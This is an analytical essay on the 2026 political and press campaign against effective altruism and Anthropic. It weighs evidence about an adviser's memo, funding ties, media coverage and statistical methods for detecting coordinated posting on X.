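In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House drafted it with Trump in mind. They don't name the adviser or report who, if anyone, commissioned the memo. It is therefore wrong to call it a White House memo without qualification, although White House staff read it.

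The adviser portrays effective altruism as a fringe, cult-like group that "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser says it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possibly machine minds over Americans. Other topics seem chosen to upset conservative readers, including abortion, veganism and something like civil rights for digital minds. The adviser also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, but doesn't tie him to those causes.

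In the memo, the adviser also singles out Anthropic. The adviser names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who "built the network", notes that Daniela's husband used to run a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety, and calls these ties "The Anthropic knot".

Most of the individual ties are real, although Open Philanthropy also funded much besides AI safety. The claim that the Amodeis built the movement is an exaggeration, and both deny belonging to it. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials are weak evidence, because Anthropic has an interest in distancing itself from an unpopular label. The adviser doesn't directly connect Amodei to abortion, veganism or rights for machines, but putting the names and the causes in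 one document helps readers make that connection themselves.

Trump's allies targeted Amodei rather than Altman, Hassabis or Musk, who had called for a slowdown on the same day. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Amodei made an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". A source close to the administration called Amodei the embodiment of a "globalist approach to innovation". A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous".

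The memo is the best evidence so far of deliberate message-writing, but it came too late to explain the first attacks. Trump's "hoax" remarks, the Pentagon's slogan and Michael's interview all date from the week before it began to circulate. Shyam Sankar of Palantir had published his essay, which also mentioned shrimp, on 14 September. The adviser seems to have collected existing criticisms and directed them at Amodei. The memo could have influenced attacks after 21 September, and its less common phrases, such as "the Anthropic knot", would help trace that influence. Complaints about shrimp would not, because critics had been making them for some time.

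### Republicans who want safeguards

Many Republicans had already refused to follow the administration on AI. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how they helped defeat the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025. The House had passed the ban as part of Trump's main budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, objected in a letter that 16 other governors signed. In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri led the resistance, and Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also rebelled.

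Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, tried to save it by shortening it to five years and adding exemptions. He negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but their deal collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others contacted her office in outrage. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to one. That margin overstates the opposition. One lobbyist who followed the vote said that everyone had realised there weren't enough votes to keep the ban, and senators had little reason to be on the losing side at one in the morning.

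Few of these Republicans sound like effective altruists. Angela Paxton, a state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from harmful uses of AI, and the federal ban would have undone it. She wanted light regulation and guardrails. The governors were defending the powers of their states. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, thinks trying to create something greater than the human mind is one of the most "blasphemous endeavors" possible. He has written a book against transhumanism, which puts him closer to the critics of effective altruism than to its members.

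This makes "Americanism, not effective altruism" a poor reply to them. A voter can distrust AI companies because a chatbot might harm a child, or because a machine shouldn't rival God's creation, without caring what Oxford philosophers think about future generations. Some of the groups that campaigned against the ban were also bipartisan, and they won partly because of people like Bannon, which complicates Krishnan's picture of an AI safety lobby allied with the left.

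The split continued into 2026. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported in the spring that Paxton was again resisting White House plans to override state laws, and that divisions within Trump's coalition were hindering a deal in Congress. By September, Curi and Caputo were describing AI safety as a bipartisan concern. Forlini found people who worried that the attacks on effective altruism would break up the emerging agreement between the parties. The prospect of breaking it up might be enough to motivate the attacks.

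### The documented links

The best-documented link between an official and a political group is between Sacks and Innovation Council Action. He endorsed the group when it started, and it now promotes him in return. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that lists three directors. Two of them, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, are the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political fundraiser who manages Vance's relations with donors.

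Craft replied that it neither funds the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may join non-profit boards in a personal capacity. Even if that is true, two of Sacks's senior colleagues direct a group that repeats his warnings about regulatory capture. The group's public leader, Taylor Budowich, is a former White House deputy chief of staff. The officer who filed and then withdrew the request to dissolve the group is also treasurer of MAGA Inc, a pro-Trump committee that Budowich founded.

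Michael has a weaker connection to the group. In August 2026, three weeks before Coxon resigned, he spoke at a discussion of AI policy with Breitbart News that Innovation Council Action sponsored. Speaking at the event doesn't mean he agreed to run a campaign for the sponsor, but he and the group evidently knew of each other before September.

Leading the Future is tied to the administration through its donors Andreessen and Brockman, who have also backed Trump financially. The network wants the same national rulebook as the White House, but it spent money on Democrats, and the White House disliked that enough to welcome a competitor. The two sides' decision to set up rival groups is evidence against treating the AI industry and the Trump administration as one organisation.

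Sacks's podcast, All-In, also gave investors and the president's circle a shared platform. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the alliance between Silicon Valley and Trump's movement as an unlikely marriage of convenience that has lasted remarkably well. People who meet this often could agree on a position without writing anything down, but they could equally reach the same position because they listen to the same podcast. A list of directors can't show which happened. A draft of the Pentagon's post that came from outside the department could, as could an invoice from the adviser who wrote the memo.

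## How the press has covered the movement

Officials' attacks reached most people through the press, and some journalists had been hostile to effective altruism long before September 2026. In 2022 most of the prominent articles were about an unusually generous philosopher. After FTX collapsed, journalists wrote more about misconduct, then about influence in Washington, and finally about a movement in conflict with the Trump administration. These were changes of emphasis, since critics were already writing in 2022 and admirers still were in 2026.

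### The book and the bankruptcy

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism to a general audience, came out in August 2022. The next month, in Salon's *Selling “longtermism”*, Émile Torres complained of a "media blitz" of articles by or about MacAskill in the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian, Time and the BBC. Truthdig's equally hostile *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* calls the leading outlets' coverage "mostly favorable" and adds that MacAskill went on *The Daily Show*. Such profiles focused on MacAskill himself, an Oxford philosopher who lived modestly and gave away much of what he earned. But even the New Yorker's long and friendly profile, by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, asked in its subheading whether a movement that had set out to help the global poor had lost its way by worrying about runaway AI.

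Torres presented the movement as a marketing operation. The best evidence for this is a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill weighed two definitions of longtermism. He thought the stronger one, that long-run outcomes matter most, was probably right, but he favoured the weaker one, that they matter a lot, because more of the public and more policymakers would find it attractive. Torres also cites the Centre for Effective Altruism's advice to members on talking to journalists, which is much less damning. The Centre told them to stay calm, be gracious about people who disagree and not oversell the movement, as any press office would.

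Other critics came from both left and right that year. In October MIT Technology Review called the movement's philosophy "a conservative project" that left decisions to a small set of technocrats. In *‘Effective Altruism’ Is Another Term for Media Bias*, Kessler (2026) recalls telling readers of the Wall Street Journal four years earlier that effective altruism was neither effective nor altruistic. That earlier article and the one in MIT Technology Review both appeared before FTX failed.

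Within a week of the bankruptcy, Vox published messages in which Sam Bankman-Fried agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. The reporter, Kelsey Piper, was a longtime effective altruist. Time, which had put MacAskill on its cover in August 2022, turned in February 2023 to how members of the movement treated one another. *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023) reported that seven women connected to the movement had described harassment, coercion and sexual assault within it. Seven accounts are enough to show that there was a problem, but not whether it was worse than in other communities of young professionals who live, work and date together. Time's editors also seem to have been unsure how to present the article. The headline attributes the description of a toxic culture to "these women", while the title that appears when the link is shared attributes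 it to "critics", a word that poorly fits women describing what had happened to them.

### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". He reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told him that such fellows might lead lawmakers to focus on remote catastrophes and to favour rules that suited the leading AI companies.

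The salaries were worth reporting because few readers could have discovered them for themselves, but a dozen salaries are not nearly enough evidence for "took over." Congress employs thousands of people, and outside groups have long paid for fellows there. That December, Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through a scientific association. Salaries show who had the chance to influence a bill. To show that they did, a reporter would need evidence such as a clause that a fellow drafted and that the senator would not otherwise have proposed.

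*“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on the left-leaning finance blog Naked Capitalism, recommended the October article to readers who had missed it. In its headline, the blog replaced "took over" with "infiltrates" and gave the purpose as AI policies that favour Silicon Valley. Three years later, David Sacks accused organisations in the same network of wanting rules that would handicap American AI. The blog and Sacks inferred opposite motives from much the same grants, although a rule could conceivably have both effects by protecting a few large companies and holding back the rest.

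By then some writers were calling the movement a cult. In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published in the British magazine Spiked days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Orlowski (2023) wrote that the board consisted of "EA enthusiasts". Only two of the directors who removed him had known ties to the movement. Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published in Politico that December, was more careful. It attributed the charge to "some observers", but it also described "a small army of adherents" descending on the capital. Politico's focus had shifted from who paid the fellows to what they believed. The technology news site Techmeme listed the article as Bordelon (2023), *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult*, so people who only skimmed the headlines saw the cult label but hardly any of the reporting.

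### Autumn 2026

Some of the hostile articles of 2026 came out before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (13 August 2026) warned that employees of AI companies would soon have well over $100 billion to give away. It also said that 1,200 of those employees had urged the White House to slow their companies down, but they had asked only for the means to slow them down if necessary.

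After the Pentagon's post in September, outlets across the political spectrum published explanations of the movement. Conservative writers mostly described it as a sect or a conspiracy. Strom (2026) revived the FTX scandal in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the website Hot Air. The title's financial claim has a basis because FTX did invest in Anthropic, but FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024. In *Effective altruism*, published in the Washington Examiner, Carroll (2026) called the movement the "atheist religion" of the global tech elite.

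The New York Post made the most specific accusation, that a "progressive cult-like movement" had "embedded over 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms". *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, a rebuttal by a blogger who supports effective altruism, goes through the article almost sentence by sentence and finds many errors. The Post dated the movement's founding to the 1970s, about thirty years too early. It said effective altruists think foreign aid is inefficient, though they were among the loudest opponents of the Trump administration's aid cuts. It also said they believe unchecked AI "will destroy us all", but the two founders, MacAskill and Toby Ord, put the chance of extinction from AI at about 2% and 10% respectively.

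The figure of 80 is harder to judge because "embedded" covers different kinds of cases. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets part of its money from foundations in the movement, pays the full salaries of reporters at outlets including Time, Bloomberg and the Guardian. The Post also named the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who has encouraged his readers to give to GiveWell's recommended charities. Unlike a columnist's opinion about charities, a salary from an interested foundation creates a conflict of interest that readers should know about. The blogger dismisses this conflict too quickly by replying that the funding was already public, since someone reading about AI in the Guardian is unlikely to look up who pays the reporter. Still, the payments don't show that anyone shaped the stories, and Piper's interview with Bankman-Fried shows how much damage a journalist from inside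 the movement can do to it.

Kessler made a similar charge in the Wall Street Journal on 25 October, writing that the movement was placing journalists in newsrooms "to tell us how artificial intelligence will kill us all". News Corp owns both the Journal and the Post, so these two articles are weaker evidence of general alarm than two from unconnected publishers would be.

The business press and the news agencies focused more on the quarrel. Scribner called effective altruism an "obscure philosophy" that had become the president's "bogeyman". Forlini explained that the movement was a convenient target because its members were easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. Those in a 2024 survey were 75% white and 68.8% male, with an average age of 32. AFP, the French news agency, quoted people at a conference in New York and described the movement as still growing but hard to define.

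The administration's hostility won effective altruists little sympathy on the left. Futrelle, in The Nation, thought the movement's excesses were far worse than its fears about AI. Gyauch-Lewis, in The New Republic, called the Pentagon's post "seemingly unprompted", although it came only a few days after Coxon's resignation and the AI executives' calls to slow down.

| Outlet | Leaning | What it presented as the main fact |
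|---|---|---|
| New York Post | Conservative tabloid | A "cult-like" movement has put more than 80 journalists into newsrooms |
| Daily Caller | Conservative | The movement is "The AI Doomsday Cartel" |
| Washington Examiner (Carroll) | Conservative | It is a religion for rich atheists in technology |
| Fortune (Forlini) | Business | The Trump administration has made it a villain in order to resist AI regulation |
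| AFP (in eNCA) | News agency | It is growing, has no leader and wants to explain itself |
| The Economist | Free-market liberal | It is "this century's biggest idea" |
| The New Republic (Gyauch-Lewis) | Left | It gave Silicon Valley's elite an excuse for hoarding wealth |

The Washington Examiner and The New Republic are far apart politically, yet both tied the movement to a technology elite that their readers already disliked. Almost none of these articles discussed the question effective altruists start from, which is how much a comfortable person owes to strangers. *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), published in the essay magazine The Point, did. Levov first heard Peter Singer's argument about saving a drowning child while working on a farm, spent an afternoon with friends in a communal garden looking for flaws in it, and then couldn't stop thinking about it. The essay came out on 17 September,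 the week after Coxon's resignation, but it opens at a conference in October 2025, so Levov was evidently working on the subject before the political fight began.

A few prominent articles can show which descriptions of the movement were in circulation, but not how common each one was. Truthdig's "mostly favorable" is an impression, and so is any claim that the press turned against the movement after 2022. A proper content analysis would take every article that mentioned effective altruism in a fixed list of outlets and have at least two people rate each one independently. The researchers would also have to decide whether to count a news agency story once or every time an outlet reprints it. Digital Journal in Canada and eNCA in South Africa, for example, both ran AFP's story on 9 November. If fifty outlets print the same neutral story and ten others each write a hostile one, 17% of the printed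 articles are hostile, but 91% of the distinct articles are.

### The path of "shrimp over families"

Curi and Caputo (2026) made the phrase "shrimp over families" public on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The phrase was one of four such comparisons in a memo. They made clear that the political adviser to Trump who wrote the memo did not work at the White House.

Some of this criticism predated the memo. A Compact essay had objected in July that effective altruists treat a preference for "those near and dear to you" as an evolutionary defect, and Shyam Sankar of Palantir had brought up shrimp ten days before the Axios report. The adviser put shrimp and families together in a three-word phrase. Effective altruists do fund work on shrimp welfare, but the phrase suggests that they would let a family suffer for it, and no grant involves that choice.

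On 20 October Singer answered the charge, describing its source as "an internal memo circulating in the White House". People there were reading the memo, but the description omits who wrote it. He also quoted the accusation as "putting shrimp over families", although Axios had not included "putting" in its quotation. On 9 November AFP reported that "a White House memo" had accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

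In under seven weeks, an outside adviser's memo had come to be described in print as a US government document. Readers of AFP's version would naturally assume that the president's staff had written or approved it, which nobody has shown. They would also miss the memo's three other comparisons, each of which needs a different answer. AFP's journalist may simply have been short of space. But news outlets reprint agency copy unchanged, so the loose attribution appeared in Canada and South Africa on the same day, and every site that ran it would need to publish a correction.

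Singer's reply also helped to spread the phrase. His readers already like him, and some had probably never heard that effective altruists cared about shrimp. They learned that someone near the president thought so and that Singer objected. He then moved on to malaria nets and foreign aid without saying what the shrimp work is, so his readers got only his opponents' description of it. Experiments have mostly found that corrections work if they also give the true account, although psychologists once worried that repeating a false claim to correct it would make people believe it more. Singer could have said what the shrimp donations buy, and that they take nothing from anybody's children.

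The rebuttal to the New York Post has the same drawback on a larger scale. The blogger quotes the headline and much of the article, mostly to make fun of it, and so spreads the Post's claims to readers who might never have opened the paper. One commenter, who donates a significant sum to the movement's charities every year, agreed that the article was terrible but said that the movement did seem cult-like in some ways, citing defensiveness, moral pressure and leaders put on pedestals. Other "normal people" the commenter knew had also used the word "cult", without needing a newspaper to suggest it.

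### Were any of the articles planted?

Some of the tabloid pieces look, at first sight, as if somebody planted them. That accusation is serious only if an interested party paid for the article or supplied its substance, and the newspaper hid this from readers. Publicists pitch stories to reporters every day, and it is normal for a reporter to check a pitch and write it up. Much of the coverage that MacAskill's publicists got for his book in 2022 came about this way.

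The evidence that the industry prompted these stories is circumstantial. Build American AI, the industry-funded group, promised in 2025 to "expose and challenge" ideological groups, and the Daily Caller's "Cartel" resembles Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex". A list of 80 journalists is typical of a political researcher's work, but a reporter could also compile one from the websites of fellowships that name their fellows. Conservative editors had good reason to run such stories once the Pentagon had put the movement in the news, and Spiked had called the movement a cult nearly two years before the industry's first large super PAC existed.

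The mistakes in the Post's article are weak evidence against the idea that a professional planted the story, since a hurried reporter can garble a good dossier. The Post got the decade of the movement's founding wrong, whereas the adviser who wrote the White House memo got most of the personal ties right. The blogger suggested that the Post's writers had taken ketamine but did not allege that the story was planted, despite having every motive to do so.

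The claim is so far a suspicion without evidence. An invoice would prove it, or an email in which a lobbying firm sent the Post its list of 80 names before publication. Without a leak, shared mistakes would be the best clue. The Post described "progress studies" and the "Abundance movement" as offshoots of effective altruism that spread after Bankman-Fried's disgrace. Both parts of that description are wrong. If an unconnected outlet had printed the same error before the Post did, both very likely worked from the same unpublished document. An outlet that printed it afterwards could have copied the Post. Payments to influencers for promoting an article would not prove the claim, because anyone can pay to spread a story that a reporter wrote in good faith.

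## Counting posts in the September 2026 wave

Posts on X are more useful than newspaper articles for detecting coordination, because there are thousands of them and each has an author, an exact time and often a link. Johnston published a count of these posts on 25 September 2026, seventeen days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He concluded that accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and their political operatives had "in large part generated and signal-boosted" the attacks on AI safety advocates. His count is good evidence that these accounts took part heavily and openly, but much weaker evidence about how much of the wave they caused or whether they planned it together.

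### What Johnston counted

The analysis appeared in Model Republic, a publication of Johnston's campaign group, The Midas Project. Obsolete, another publication that follows the AI industry, calls the group an "industry watchdog". OpenAI had subpoenaed the group a year earlier. Johnston therefore had reasons to suspect the industry before he collected any posts, but the posts are public and other people can check them.

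He ran keyword searches on X and, with the help of AI tools, collected more than 10,000 posts and picked out dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks. He then sorted those accounts' posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and arguing that existing liability laws could do the job of new regulation. He plotted how often the accounts used each line of attack and mapped which accounts posted about which topics each day.

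Johnston acknowledges that versions of these arguments had been around for a long time, but each one spiked right after Coxon's resignation thread, which had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote. He thinks Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which proposed outside evaluators, probably explains why so many people turned on METR.

The accounts he names differ considerably in what they have at stake. The last column shows where each falls on the five-step scale from independent criticism to fake identities.

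| Account or group | Known interest | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future | Political groups that oppose AI regulation | Open organised campaigning |
| The White House | Wants national rules that override state AI laws | Open organised campaigning |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in AI and funds Leading the Future | Amplification by an interested party |
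| The All-In podcast | Ties to the White House and Innovation Council Action | Amplification by an interested party |
| Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams (the "Health Ranger") | None known | Independent criticism, as far as anyone can tell |
| Jim Stewartson, a commentator on the left | None known | Independent criticism, as far as anyone can tell |

Johnston also lists a handful of commentators whose links to the industry are uncertain and who could belong almost anywhere on the scale. Everyone in the table has a public identity, so the count found open campaigning and interested amplification but no sockpuppet accounts. It couldn't detect payment, because paid and unpaid posts look the same.

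Roemmele, Adams and Stewartson matter more than their place at the end of Johnston's list suggests, because he reports that commentators like them posted heavily. "No known ties" doesn't prove they are independent, since anyone with a secret contract would be listed the same way. But Stewartson doesn't fit well in an industry campaign, because he dismisses the fear of AI as hype from the industry itself. A super PAC backed by AI investors has little reason to pay people to say that AI companies exaggerate.

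### How he chose the accounts

Johnston selected accounts that were making the attacks, so he was bound to find attacks from them. This selection also partly explains the spikes. Suppose that 1,040 people each attack AI safety during one random week of the year, so that about 20 do it every week. If a researcher finds the people doing it in the second week of September and plots their attacks over the whole year, his chart will show a spike in that week and nothing on either side, even though nothing unusual happened.

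In September 2026, the president, the Pentagon and David Sacks all spoke up within days, and ordinary critics almost certainly posted more as well. But a chart of accounts chosen because they took part in the wave will exaggerate how sharply the attacks rose. A fairer chart would count every post on X that used the phrases, or follow accounts chosen before 8 September.

Testing the claim that certain accounts "in large part" generated the wave also requires an estimate of the total number of hostile posts. The roughly 10,000 posts Johnston collected would be half of the total if people made 20,000 in those weeks, but only 1% if they made a million. Views would be a better measure than posts, since one post from the White House can reach more people than a thousand posts from accounts with fifty followers each. Industry and government accounts could easily have written a tiny share of the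 posts and still received most of the views. That would support Johnston's conclusion that the wave was "signal-boosted" by these accounts, but it wouldn't show that they "generated" it.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. One of Sacks's allies could run the same kind of search for posts warning that AI could kill everyone, pick out the few dozen accounts that make the warning most often, and check who they work for. He would surely find Anthropic employees, staff of AI safety charities and people with grants from Coefficient Giving, and their posts would also spike after 8 September. He might then announce that connected accounts had generated the alarm. Most readers who accept Johnston's conclusion would reject that one, and they'd be right to ask for more evidence, because people who work on a subject post about it more than others do, particularly in a week when it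 leads the news.

Johnston could, for example, have counted how often people with no stake in AI made the same attacks, or checked whether the industry's accounts made them before everyone else did. The second check would be especially useful, because a campaign that generates a wave should be early. If the political groups' accounts began using a new phrase a day before unconnected critics did, the groups could have started it. If the critics used it first, the groups were repeating it.

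### One news event and many independent posters

Within days of Coxon's thread, people had other reasons to post. Amodei's essay came out on the Saturday, and on the Monday Bass (2026) posted a long thread calling for a Congressional investigation of Anthropic. Bass argued that METR could not be independent, because the foundation behind much of its funding held more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares. On the Wednesday Brett T. (2026) shared a New York Post article about METR with readers of the conservative site Twitchy, in *NYPost Looks Into Anthropic CEO's Woke Handpicked AI Watchdog Group*. The same day Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

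By that evening, people who disliked AI regulation had an essay to object to, a thread to borrow from and a newspaper article to link to, so two strangers could have independently posted the same link with similar comments within minutes of each other.

Trends, memes and hashtags can synchronise people through shared emotion or identity, without any strategy behind it, according to *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the field. Accounts that do coordinate also tend to burst into activity during big events, so a burst after 8 September would be expected with or without a campaign.

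Public feeling also made a large independent reaction more likely than it would have been a few years earlier. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who quit his job in May 2023 with a similar warning. AI mostly astonished people then, and Hinton's warning had no public backlash to draw on. By 2026 there was a backlash, and politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz had taken up the subject. People who want AI built quickly therefore had much more reason to respond to Coxon than to Hinton.

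Some of the nine lines of attack are better evidence of coordination than others. The surge of posts about METR can be explained by Amodei's proposal, which put outside evaluators in the news. The posts about liability law are harder to explain, since a researcher's resignation wouldn't make most people think of it. If a dozen accounts with no legal background had all started praising liability law on the same afternoon, a shared briefing would be a reasonable guess. Even then, they could have been responding independently to lawmakers' calls for regulation, since a common reply to such calls is that the courts can already handle the problem.

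### How researchers look for coordination

Researchers have tried for years to distinguish coordination from coincidence, but they don't fully agree on what coordination is. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues reviewed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) and found limited agreement on a definition and methods too different to compare easily. In 2018 Facebook defined "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as people or pages working together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing. In 2019 it added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. Real people who secretly agree to post the same line at the same hour might meet the 2018 definition, because they are hiding what they're doing, but not the 2019 one.

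Most methods for detecting coordinated accounts resemble the one in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). The analyst assumes that real users act somewhat independently, and treats a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. She first picks a trace that a campaign would probably leave, such as shared links, identical images or posting times. She lists which accounts left which traces and scores every pair of accounts by overlap. Then she keeps only the highest-scoring pairs and looks for clusters among them. Pacheco and colleagues also recommend reading the clusters' posts by hand.

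Timing is the simplest sign of coordination, but analysts use different cut-offs. *Disinformation Echo-Chambers on Facebook* (2023), a study of Facebook groups, counted posts as near-simultaneous if they came within 30 seconds of each other. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) includes a test for accounts that use the same hashtag or link within five minutes. Pacheco and colleagues used 30-minute intervals to find accounts promoting cryptocurrencies so that someone could sell at a higher price. They required at least eight posts from each account, because almost any two people will post in the same half hour once or twice.

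Researchers can also estimate the cut-off from the data. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) measured the gaps between successive shares of the same link and found that two overlapping patterns fitted them best, one of near-simultaneous shares and one of slower, ordinary sharing. This is better than guessing, but the data came from two days in March 2021. Ordinary sharing also speeds up in a week like the one after Coxon's resignation, so a cut-off from a quieter time would flag many people who were not coordinating.

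Copied text is stronger evidence of coordination than timing is, but people can also post the same words independently. A common measure of similarity finds the runs of characters that two posts share, doubles their combined length, and divides by the total length of both posts. "Follow the money behind AI doom" and "Follow the money behind AI panic" score 0.86 out of 1, above the 0.7 that *Detecting Coordinated Activities* uses as its threshold. Two posts from people who pressed the share button under the same news article would also score above 0.7, because the button writes the message for them. Everyone who quoted the Pentagon's slogan about effective altruism also posted the same words, including those who were making fun of it.

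Johnston had used the copied-text test himself in January. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), he found suspiciously similar posts from over a dozen conservative influencers who opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording is more specific evidence of coordination than a count of posts by topic. A dozen people can easily decide in the same week that effective altruism is a cult, but they are less likely to independently write the same sentences about an export bill that few of their followers had heard of. Still, Johnston wrote only that the similarities "hint at" a coordinated effort, and unpaid influencers who had read the same talking points would also have produced them.

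All these methods can detect coordination without showing whether anything is wrong with it. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags around the 2018 midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts. All had posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that sent the president a message whenever someone died from gun violence. Its users were coordinated but not necessarily deceiving anyone. To show who is behind a set of posts, researchers need different evidence, such as the tracking links that Model Republic later followed to a marketing company.

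### How often strangers match by luck

Timing alone is weak evidence of coordination. If two people who have never heard of each other each post ten times at random moments in a 14-hour day, their posts form 100 pairs. The day has 840 minutes, so the chance that the second post in a pair lands within a minute of the first, before or after, is about 2 in 840. Across 100 pairs, that gives an average of about 0.24 coincidences a day, or 3.3 in two weeks.

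If every post also carries one of 200 equally popular links, only one coincidence in 200 will involve the same link. The expected number of these matches is about 0.02 in two weeks, so these two people would match by luck roughly once every two years.

An investigator usually compares more than two accounts, and the number of coincidental matches grows with the number of pairs. Fifty accounts make 1,225 pairs. A looser cut-off adds many more coincidental matches.

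| Posts no more than this far apart | Matches per pair in two weeks | Matches per pair with the same link | Same-link matches among fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.7 | 0.008 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 3.3 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 0.08 | 102 |
| 30 minutes | 98 | 0.5 | 602 |

Someone who watched fifty unconnected critics for two weeks could expect to find about twenty cases in which two of them posted the same link within the one-minute cut-off. A screenshot of any one of these cases would look like strong evidence of coordination.

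Real people don't post at random, and coincidental matches become much more common on a big news day. Suppose a story breaks and all fifty people, without coordinating, each make their ten posts in the next two hours. Suppose also that a fifth of the posts link to one popular article, such as the New York Post's piece on METR, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 199 links. The expected number of same-link matches within a minute then rises from about 1.5 a day to about 88.

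Repeated matches on obscure links are much harder to explain as coincidence. Under the original assumptions of random posting times and equally popular links, the chance that any of the 1,225 pairs of accounts would match three times in two weeks is about one in a thousand. If an investigator found five such pairs in September 2026, all matching on links that hardly anyone else was reading, that would be strong evidence that those accounts weren't acting independently.

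### Comparing real accounts with chance

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to real data, where some people post far more than others and some links are far more popular. They give each link, hashtag or reposted message a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item. In a set of 1,000 accounts, a link shared by half of them gets a weight of 1.1, and one shared by ten gets 4.6. Because the method multiplies the two accounts' weights, a match on the rare link counts nearly 18 times as much as a match on the common one.

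They then estimate how similar two accounts would look if each had picked its material blindly. They match posts to items at random 100,000 times, keeping each account's number of posts and each item's overall popularity the same. If only a handful of the random versions are as similar as the real pair, the similarity probably isn't luck.

The results can differ sharply from what a person would guess by looking. In data from a Cuban influence operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with hashtag similarity scores near 0.74 out of 1. Fewer than 1 in 100 random versions of the less active pair were that similar, compared with more than 90 in 100 for the more active pair. People who post hundreds of times use most of the popular hashtags, so they look alike. This could mislead anyone studying the September wave, because the accounts that attract suspicion are usually the ones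 that post the most.

Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine operations that the platforms had already identified. Given one account from an operation and one ordinary account, the best version rated the operation's account as more suspicious about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation, but on one of the Iranian operations it was right only 34% of the time, meaning it usually rated the ordinary account as more suspicious.

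The method has two limits that would matter in September 2026. It doesn't account for shared interests, so investors who read the same newsletters may look coordinated when they just have similar tastes. It also needs many posts from each account, so it would leave out an influencer who was paid for a single thread about Anthropic. Of the roughly 152,000 accounts in the nine datasets, only about 10,000 had posted enough for Silva and colleagues to test.

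Even with these limits, this method would improve on counting posts by topic. Someone would have to collect posts from Johnston's accounts and from a few thousand other people who posted about AI in the same weeks, then check which pairs of accounts overlapped more than their activity and the popularity of their links would predict. The main obstacle is that most platforms share very little data with researchers.

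### Accounts chosen before the wave

A comparison group might come from a study that two researchers posted on the effective altruism forum before the wave began. They started with about 50 accounts on X that they considered serious about AI and looked at whom those accounts followed, then whom the new accounts followed, and so on. They ranked everyone by how many influential accounts followed them. They then collected up to 1,000 posts from each of the top 740 or so accounts, going back no further than March 2023, for a total of about 400,000 posts. An AI model summarised each person's views, and the researchers sorted the summaries into five groups.

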